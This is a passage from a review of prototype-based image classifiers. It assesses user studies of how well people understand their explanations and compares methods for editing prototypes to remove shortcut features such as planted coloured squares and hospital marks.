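However, the experiment doesn't show that the explanations cause over-reliance, because no group judged the predictions without them. Kim, Meister and colleagues left out such a group because participants who saw neither a species name nor an explanation would have had nothing to judge. People who assume that computer models are usually right would also accept more than half of the wrong predictions. Separating the effect of the explanations from the effect of this assumption would require a task in which people can judge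 a prediction without an explanation.

ProtoTree's poor result seems to come from its prototypes rather than its tree structure. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly. In another version of the task, they looked for the first step in ProtoTree's explanation that they disagreed with, but they judged whether it had reached the right species with only 52.8% accuracy, which they could have achieved by guessing.

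### Anticipating a car's failures

Vamshi and Yang included a group without explanations when they tested their automatically chosen prototypes for a simulated racing car. Twenty-five people saw an example situation for each action, such as accelerating or turning left. Another 25 read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely in 20 scenes.

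The car drove safely in ten scenes from the standard track, and the two groups gave these scenes similar ratings. It failed in all ten of the other scenes, which had new types of road and red obstacles. People who had seen the prototypes gave these scenes lower safety ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate safety. Vamshi and Yang show the ratings only in a chart and report no test of whether the difference could be due to chance.

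The result is encouraging because it concerns the model's failures and compares giving people prototypes with giving them no explanation. But every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar scene ended in failure, so participants could do well just by noticing that a scene looked different from the prototypes. The prototypes may have taught them what the car's normal surroundings look like rather than how it chooses its actions. This is useful, since many models do worse in unfamiliar conditions, but it would not help someone foresee a failure on an ordinary bend or recognise that the car could cope with a new road surface. A test of understanding would need to include both cases.

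### Can people predict the model's answer?

In the main HIVE task, participants saw four possible predictions for a photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. For the prototype networks, Kim, Meister and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the task did not test whether people can spot the network's errors. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time for ProtoPNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree, compared with 71.2% for GradCAM and 45.6% for BagNet.

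The figures for the two prototype networks are not strictly comparable. ProtoTree had 511 branching points and up to ten steps per prediction, which overwhelmed people in early trials. The final version showed participants the tree's earlier decisions and had them make only the last two, which led to one of four species. They made each decision by judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph. ProtoPNet's explanations also took a lot of work. Participants spent an average of 13.6 minutes on its studies, about twice as long as on GradCAM's.

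Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise several objections to HIVE. HIVE covers only two prototype networks, both on the same dataset. It asks for ratings on a fine scale, which people may interpret differently. It marks prototypes with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird when the network responded to the background. Davoodi and colleagues also say that HIVE uses class labels to judge prototypes, although participants may not know the species. This objection seems weaker than the others, because HIVE hid the names and asked only which explanation was convincing.

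Their most important objection is that HIVE does not follow the network's procedure. It groups the prototypes by class and hides the similarity scores, which the network adds up to choose a class. Participants therefore have to guess how close each match is.

Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype networks on photographs of birds, cars, and other animals such as dogs and cats. They also recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, but required them to pass a qualifying test. Some participants judged whether a prototype marked a relevant part of the animal or car. Others judged whether a prototype and the region it matched showed similar things. In a third task, participants saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes for a photograph and had to say which class the network had chosen.

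| Network | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype move relative to each other, and SPARROW adds training terms meant to make prototypes distinct and narrow in scope. People judged both models' prototypes slightly worse than the original ProtoPNet's.

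In the last column, people predicted ProtoPNet's answer 96% of the time, which appears to contradict HIVE. However, each prototype came with a class number and a confidence score, and participants were instructed to look at the numbers. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 12, anyone can guess, without looking at the birds, that the network chose class 12. ProtoPool was probably harder because each of its prototypes came with three class numbers.

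Davoodi and colleagues also kept only photographs for which the ten prototypes alone led the network to the same answer as its full set. This makes the task fair, since people can't predict an answer from information they don't have, but it limits the results to the predictions that are easiest to explain. Only 39% of ProtoPool's predictions on birds stayed the same with 100 of its 202 prototypes, and only 12% with ten, so the 48.8% applies to a small, favourable share of its predictions.

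People do much worse when they can't count class numbers. In a second EPIC study, Borycki and colleagues showed participants a photograph with explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes and asked which of the two the network had chosen, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Correct choices, birds | Correct choices, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LucidPPN | 67.9% | |
| InfoDisent | 64.7% | 59.3% |
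| ProtoConcepts | 62.1% | |
| PIP-Net | 60.0% | |
| EPIC | 55.0% | 56.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 51.5% | |

Borycki and colleagues probably took the asterisked figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoConcepts, PIP-Net and LucidPPN from earlier studies, as they did with the HIVE results in their other table, so the participants and pictures may differ from EPIC's. EPIC's result was significantly better than chance, but judging by the published standard deviations, the calculation seems to have treated every answer as independent. That would overstate the certainty if some participants were consistently better than others.

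ProtoPNet's 51.5% is indistinguishable from guessing, although people predicted the same network's answers 96% of the time when they had the class numbers and scores. Choosing between the two highest-scoring classes is hard because they are often similar species. Still, the contrast suggests that people can follow how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence but learn very little from the pictures about which class it will choose. The HIVE result of 54.5% with four options falls between these two results, probably because some of its wrong options were easier to reject.

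Borycki and colleagues also tested ProDG, their method that generates prototypes with an image model. They report 73% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 57% for EPIC, but the figures come from different tasks. In the ProDG study, participants saw two explanations and picked the one that better fitted the photograph. One explanation started from the names of classes that strongly activated the network, and the other from classes chosen at random. For a photograph of a spaniel, it is much easier to choose between pictures of dogs and pictures of teapots than between pictures of two dog breeds. The result shows that ProDG's pictures are related to the input, but not that they explain the network better than EPIC's prototypes do.

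The ProDG study was also small. Borycki and colleagues don't give the number of participants, but the published p-value implies only 60 to 75 answers on ImageNet. If everyone judged three ImageNet examples, as the description suggests, that is 20 to 25 people.

### Do people see the matches?

Earlier tests with noise and compression showed that a network's similarity scores can depend on details no person would notice. HIVE and the study by Davoodi and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the matched patches look. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the two were almost unrelated.

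The evidence for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores aren't comparable between photographs, so Kim, Meister and colleagues compared ranks instead, where a negative correlation would indicate agreement. They found correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically significant, and concluded that people and the network judge similarity differently. But the p-values they report, 0.49 and 0.12, fit a calculation with only ten points, and with so few, even a fairly strong correlation would often fail to reach significance. Since the −0.52 correlation is also in the direction of agreement, the result leaves open whether people and ProtoPNet judge similarity in the same way.

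Davoodi and colleagues' results are stronger evidence of a problem. For every network, people judged fewer than half of the matches similar. The highest share was 43%, for TesNet. The wording may have lowered these figures somewhat. Participants saw two matches at a time and could choose the more similar one, "Both" or "None", so some may have picked the better match when both were acceptable. But if they had always picked exactly one, the average would have been 50%. It was well below that, so they chose "None" more often than "Both".

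A network can choose the right class even when its prototypes are poor matches. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on seven kinds of animal with one prototype for each, and it was still about 88% accurate, although the prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. A picture only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the other six, so the two don't have to look alike.

Pardyl and colleagues showed 120 people image patches that illustrated one prototype, then asked them to predict which of four regions in a new picture the prototype matched. Participants were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, a method that builds its concepts on a network trained with images and text. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

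The study had several strengths. Pardyl and colleagues drew the test pictures at random, chose one of the four most important prototypes for each picture's prediction, and hid which method the prototype came from. Each person answered 21 questions, seven for each method, on birds, cars and a mixture of objects. The results show that people can often work out where a prototype will match in a picture they haven't seen, which means they understand one step in the model. The study didn't test whether they could then predict the class or recognise an error. Both may be harder with DisParQ, because it has another network between its prototypes and the class score.

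### Understanding and liking

People value explanations even when they don't help much. At the end of the HIVE studies, participants said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as driving. These averages cover all four methods, including ProtoTree, whose explanations had hardly helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

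Participants also overestimated how well they understood the explanations. On average, they rated their understanding at 3.7 out of 5 after reading how the method worked and 3.8 after completing the task. The average fell to 3.5 when they learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than expected, and none said they had done better.

The quality of individual prototypes is a poor guide to how useful the whole explanation is. Participants in Davoodi and colleagues' study approved of 89.6% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 65.5% of ProtoPNet's, yet ProtoPNet did better in both HIVE tasks. A prototype can mark a bird's head accurately without helping people identify the species. Conversely, participants in Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' study could nearly always name the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes but considered only 27% of them fully useful for identifying it.

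Several newer studies rely heavily on opinions of this kind. Participants in the DisParQ study rated how consistently each prototype showed the same feature, and they rated DisParQ significantly higher than the two methods it was compared with. However, they saw the patches that activated each prototype most, which tend to look more consistent than its other matches. Vamshi and Yang asked people how well their prototypes represented the car's actions. The automatic prototypes did about as well as the hand-picked ones for acceleration, but people slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions.

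Most of the ProDG study also concerned preferences. When participants ranked three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision, the average rank was 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC, where lower is better. Borycki and colleagues report that the two smaller differences were significant but the largest, between ProDG and EPIC, was not. That can't be right if all three comparisons used the same threshold, so the ranking is doubtful. Participants also could not see how the model reached its decision, so they could judge only how plausible each explanation looked.

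Automatic scores need no participants, but they may not be a good substitute for such studies. Kim, Meister and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and three standard measures of how well GradCAM's heatmap located the object. They did not test the scores that researchers use for prototypes, but those scores can't be assumed to predict human performance any better. One HIVE study with 50 participants cost $70, so asking people needn't be expensive.

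The people in the HIVE studies had little experience with machine learning, and most were presumably not bird experts. An ornithologist might notice that a prototype shows the wrong wing bars, and a radiologist might notice that two shadows on a scan are only superficially similar. Experts might therefore catch more wrong predictions than these participants did, but they could also do so by recognising the bird or the disease themselves, without using the prototypes. A study would have to compare experts who see only the prediction with experts who also see the prototypes to find out whether the prototypes help.

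## Can people repair a model by editing its prototypes?

If a prototype shows a background or a hospital's mark, a person can reject it, and the model should then stop using it. For example, in a public collection of skin photographs, half of the benign lesions have a coloured calibration patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do. A network can learn that a patch means "benign", and it might then miss a cancer photographed beside one.

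Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, propose that clinicians switch such prototypes off. Their skin network uses 119 prototypes in total and about 14 for a typical photograph. Setting a prototype's weight to zero removes its contribution without retraining. Ley and colleagues similarly suppressed prototypes in their language model PRISM. Other methods correct a network by training it on images in which doctors have outlined the relevant areas, which takes far more work.

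Sometimes it is better to repair the data. In a set of ankle X-rays, one prototype showed casts and splints, which revealed that the set included follow-up scans the hospital had meant to exclude. Removing those scans before training prevents the network from learning to recognise a fracture by the cast.

### Why deletion may not be enough

Deleting a prototype can fail because other prototypes may carry the same information, or because the network may have relied on the deleted one so heavily that it performs badly without it (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*).

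Suppose a network is trained on photos of spaniels on lawns and terriers on pavement, and its spaniel prototypes include one for grass and one for a paw. The backbone's embedding of a paw also reflects the ground under it, so the paw prototype scores 2.4 on a lawn and 0.7 on a sofa. If someone deletes the grass prototype but keeps the harmless-looking paw prototype, a terrier on a lawn still gets extra points for "spaniel". Something similar may have happened when Schlinge and colleagues removed presumed background prototypes from ProtoPNet, since the remaining ones overlapped the background about as much as before. The bird classifier that stayed accurate with car prototypes also shows that prototypes can carry a lot of information that seems unrelated to them.

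Deleting a prototype doesn't change the backbone layers that come before it, so they still encode the misleading information. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) studied shortcuts, which are misleading features that happen to predict the class in the training data. It found that no single layer of an image network accounted for them. Earlier layers typically encoded the misleading feature, and later layers lost useful ones.

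Ordinary retraining can bring the fault back. Enouen and Galhotra removed background concepts such as "beach", "lake" and "forest" from a model that classifies birds by named concepts. When they retrained its last layer on the same pictures, the model began to use "water" and "bamboo" instead.

### Forbidding a prototype

ProtoPDebug, an earlier method, tries to prevent such relapses by penalising the network for learning a rejected prototype again. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, designed it for ProtoPNet. In each round, a person looks at the training pictures that match each prototype most closely. If a match shows something irrelevant, the program cuts out that patch and adds its embedding to a forbidden list, for one class or for all of them. The person can also mark good patches to keep. The program then retrains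 the network with two extra penalties:

forgetting = (1/K) Σ_c max_{p∈P_c, f∈F_c} s(p, f),

remembering = −(1/K) Σ_c min_{p∈P_c, v∈V_c} s(p, v).

Here K is the number of classes, P_c is the set of prototypes for class c, F_c and V_c are its forbidden and valued patches, and s is ProtoPNet's similarity score. The forgetting penalty depends on the closest match between a class's prototypes and its forbidden patches. Since the score falls with distance, training pushes prototypes away from forbidden patches. The remembering penalty pulls them towards valued patches. The rounds continue until the person finds nothing more to reject.

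Bontempelli and colleagues first deliberately introduced a fault by adding coloured squares to the training pictures of three out of five bird species, with a different colour for each of the three. The test pictures had no squares. In the final version of the paper, ProtoPDebug needed only one marked square per species to match a network trained on clean pictures. A rival method that used outlines of the relevant area did not reach that level, even with an outline for every training picture. ProtoPDebug sometimes learned to use water, which nobody had marked as forbidden.

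The next experiment used pictures with natural backgrounds, for the five species where backgrounds caused the most trouble. In each round, ten new participants judged whether patches showed part of a bird or only background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. The original prototypes included branches and sky. After the first correction, the network mostly stopped using these but began to use the sea for one species. After the second, the participants accepted every prototype. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. This is a real change in behaviour, but its size is a rough estimate because there were about 20 test pictures per species.

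The hardest test was detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where networks often rely on marks and other traces of how a hospital makes its images. Bontempelli and colleagues did the editing themselves and tested the network on scans from other collections. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still poor. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative scans, so labelling every scan positive would give an F1 of 0.51 for the COVID class. If the published score averages both classes, labelling every scan negative would give 0.40.

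### Choosing among many good last layers

ProtoPDebug retrains the whole network after each round, which is slow, and a rejected prototype may still return. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining by finding many good models in advance. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that fit the data about equally well. The set for a complete image network is far too large to compute, so their method, Proto-RSet, fixes the backbone and the prototypes and varies only the weights of the last layer.

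Each prototype counts only towards its own class, so the last layer has one weight per prototype. Let w* be the list of weights with the lowest training loss. Near it, the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*),

where H is a table that describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights change, alone or together. Proto-RSet accepts all weights whose loss is at most, for example, 10% above the minimum. These weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball centred on w*. Dropping a prototype means keeping only the points where its weight is zero, which is a flat slice through the ellipsoid. The slice is itself an ellipsoid, so the person can drop another prototype in the same way. If the slice misses the ellipsoid, the program reports that no good model in the set can do without that prototype.

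Suppose a grass prototype and an ear prototype both have a weight of 1 in the best model. That model's loss is 1.00, and the highest acceptable loss is 1.10. The diagonal entries of H are 0.5, and the off-diagonal entries are 0.4 because the two prototypes usually score highly in the same pictures. Setting only the grass weight to zero raises the loss to 1.25, which is over the limit. If the ear weight also rises to 1.8, the loss is 1.09, so the edited model is acceptable.

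A person can also require a prototype to keep at least a certain weight. The program applies these requirements after the deletions, because they leave a set that is no longer an ellipsoid. If no good model meets the requirements, the program can add randomly chosen training patches as new prototypes and recompute the set. Across three datasets and six backbones, computing the set took less than 20 minutes once the first network was trained, and each deletion took at most a few seconds.

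The guarantee of good performance covers only the training data, which contain the fault. In the example, the ear prototype takes over because its score rises and falls with the grass prototype's score. The scores may move together because spaniels on lawns have visible ears, or because the ear prototype responds to grass too. The model may therefore still use grass, even though Proto-RSet guarantees that the rejected prototype has no weight.

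### The user study of Proto-RSet

Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training picture of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and left the pictures of the other 100 species unchanged. The network trained on these pictures had 1,509 prototypes, and the researchers judged 27 of them to be clearly confounded, meaning they focused entirely on a square. They recruited people online to find and remove such prototypes. Of the 51 who finished, the researchers excluded 20 for finding at most two of the 27 or for removing more than two prototypes that came from pictures without a square.

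The remaining 31 people removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each in 33.6 minutes, so on average at least 50 of these were not among the 27. Some of these may have shown squares less clearly. The researchers then gave each person's choices to the other methods. The table shows the average computing time and the change in accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets. The paper doesn't give the accuracies before and after.

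| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 (0.7) |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 (10.4) |
| Deletion only | almost none | −6.4 (2.9) |
| Deletion, then retraining the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 (0.6) |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug, and its effect on accuracy was much more predictable. Retraining only the last layer preserved accuracy about as well, but it only penalizes the use of rejected prototypes, so some can regain weight. In a separate test, fixing the weights of randomly chosen prototypes at zero and refitting the other weights also preserved accuracy. Proto-RSet's main advantages are therefore its speed and its warning when a deletion would reduce accuracy too much.

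The study doesn't show that the edits repaired the network. The pictures used to measure accuracy had no squares, so a network that had stopped relying on squares and learned more about birds should have done better on them, but accuracy fell slightly with Proto-RSet. This is understandable because the square prototypes would rarely match anything in those pictures, and the backbone learns nothing new about birds when they are removed.

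The researchers also looked for leftover squares after edits by one participant who had found all 27 clear cases. Seven prototypes (0.5%) in the Proto-RSet model still focused mostly on a square, compared with 21 (6.3%) in the ProtoPDebug model. The participant could remove the seven by marking them. ProtoPDebug is designed for several rounds of feedback but had only one here, so the comparison probably understates what it can do.

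Donnelly and colleagues also edited a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes. Ten of these missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but the program warned against removing the tenth. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They present the warning as protection against an unreasonable edit, but it could equally indicate a serious fault, because a network that depends heavily on a shortcut would produce the same warning. After they added 25 random patches as prototypes, they could remove all ten and nine new ones that showed background, and accuracy returned to 70.4%.

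### Splitting a prototype in two

Some prototypes are worth keeping but mix two things, such as a bird's head and its wing. YoursProtoP, the method in *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), lets a person split such a prototype in PIP-Net. It looks for prototypes whose closest patches form two dissimilar groups, and the person labels the patches as concept A, concept B or something else. The program copies the prototype and trains one copy on A and the other on B, with the rest of the network frozen. PIP-Net's prototypes compete for each patch, so strengthening the match with one copy weakens the match with the other. Training also weakens both copies' match with patches that belong to other prototypes. The program then refits the class weights of the two copies.

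In a study with 54 people, 18 each for birds, cars and pets, participants examined the ten most suspicious prototypes in each dataset.

| Pictures | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Splits judged more consistent | Agreement between people on labels | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 9 min 45 s |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 7 min 58 s |

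People could evidently spot mixed prototypes and usually liked the results when these were split. But they were judging a change they had just requested, and no group saw a sham split for comparison. The low agreement for pets may mean that those prototypes mixed more than two things, which the method can separate only by splitting them repeatedly.

Michalski and colleagues also split ten bird prototypes automatically. Purity, the share of a prototype's closest patches that show its most common body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. These results concern how readable the prototypes are, not whether the network relies on the right features. Splitting might still help people repair a model, for instance by separating a wing from the branch behind it so that they can delete only the branch.

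*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) allows other kinds of edit. A person can correct the concepts attached to a prototype, add a new prototype from an image, or overrule a match in a single prediction.

### Testing an edit

An edit succeeds only if it changes the model's behaviour on new data in which the shortcut no longer indicates the right class. Enouen and Galhotra tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and on MetaShift, which has similar misleading patterns. Six people marked the irrelevant prototypes in PIP-Net. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy for the worst group, such as waterbirds over land.

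| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 92.3% | 71.9% | 80.9% | 52.4% |
| Deletion only | 92.6% | 74.4% | 81.4% | 55.0% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 92.4% | 72.5% | 81.2% | 53.3% |
| ProtoPDebug | 92.5% | 71.6% | 80.9% | 52.4% |
| CBDebug | 93.7% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 57.3% |

CBDebug, the paper's own method, measures how strongly each training picture matches the rejected prototypes. It then gives more weight to pictures that break the misleading pattern, such as a waterbird over land, and pastes rejected patches into pictures that follow the pattern. Retraining on this altered data makes the shortcut less useful, whereas ordinary retraining rewards the network for relearning it. ProtoPDebug did not help here, possibly because it was designed for ProtoPNet rather than PIP-Net.

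On Waterbirds, CBDebug raised average accuracy by only 1.4 points but worst-group accuracy by 7.5, so someone who checked only the average would have missed most of the improvement. The worst group remained 14 points below the average, which suggests that the network still partly used the background. The results also varied considerably between editing sessions.

As with explanations, a more direct test is to change only the suspected feature. For the birds with coloured squares, researchers could put one species' colour on pictures of another species and compare the model's answers before and after it is edited. For the skin classifier, they could add calibration patches to pictures of malignant lesions. If the patches still change the edited network's answer to "benign", the repair has failed, even if no remaining prototype shows a patch.

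Planted squares probably make editing look easier than it is. They are bright and unrelated to birds, and the participants knew what to look for, yet only four of the 51 earned the bonus for removing every faulty prototype within 30 minutes. People also recognise natural backgrounds fairly easily, as the 96% agreement in the ProtoPDebug study shows. Compression artefacts on a bird's beak would be much harder to spot, because the prototype would appear to show an ordinary beak and nobody would reject it. Testing the model on pictures from a different camera or hospital may reveal faults like this that people can't find by looking at the prototypes.
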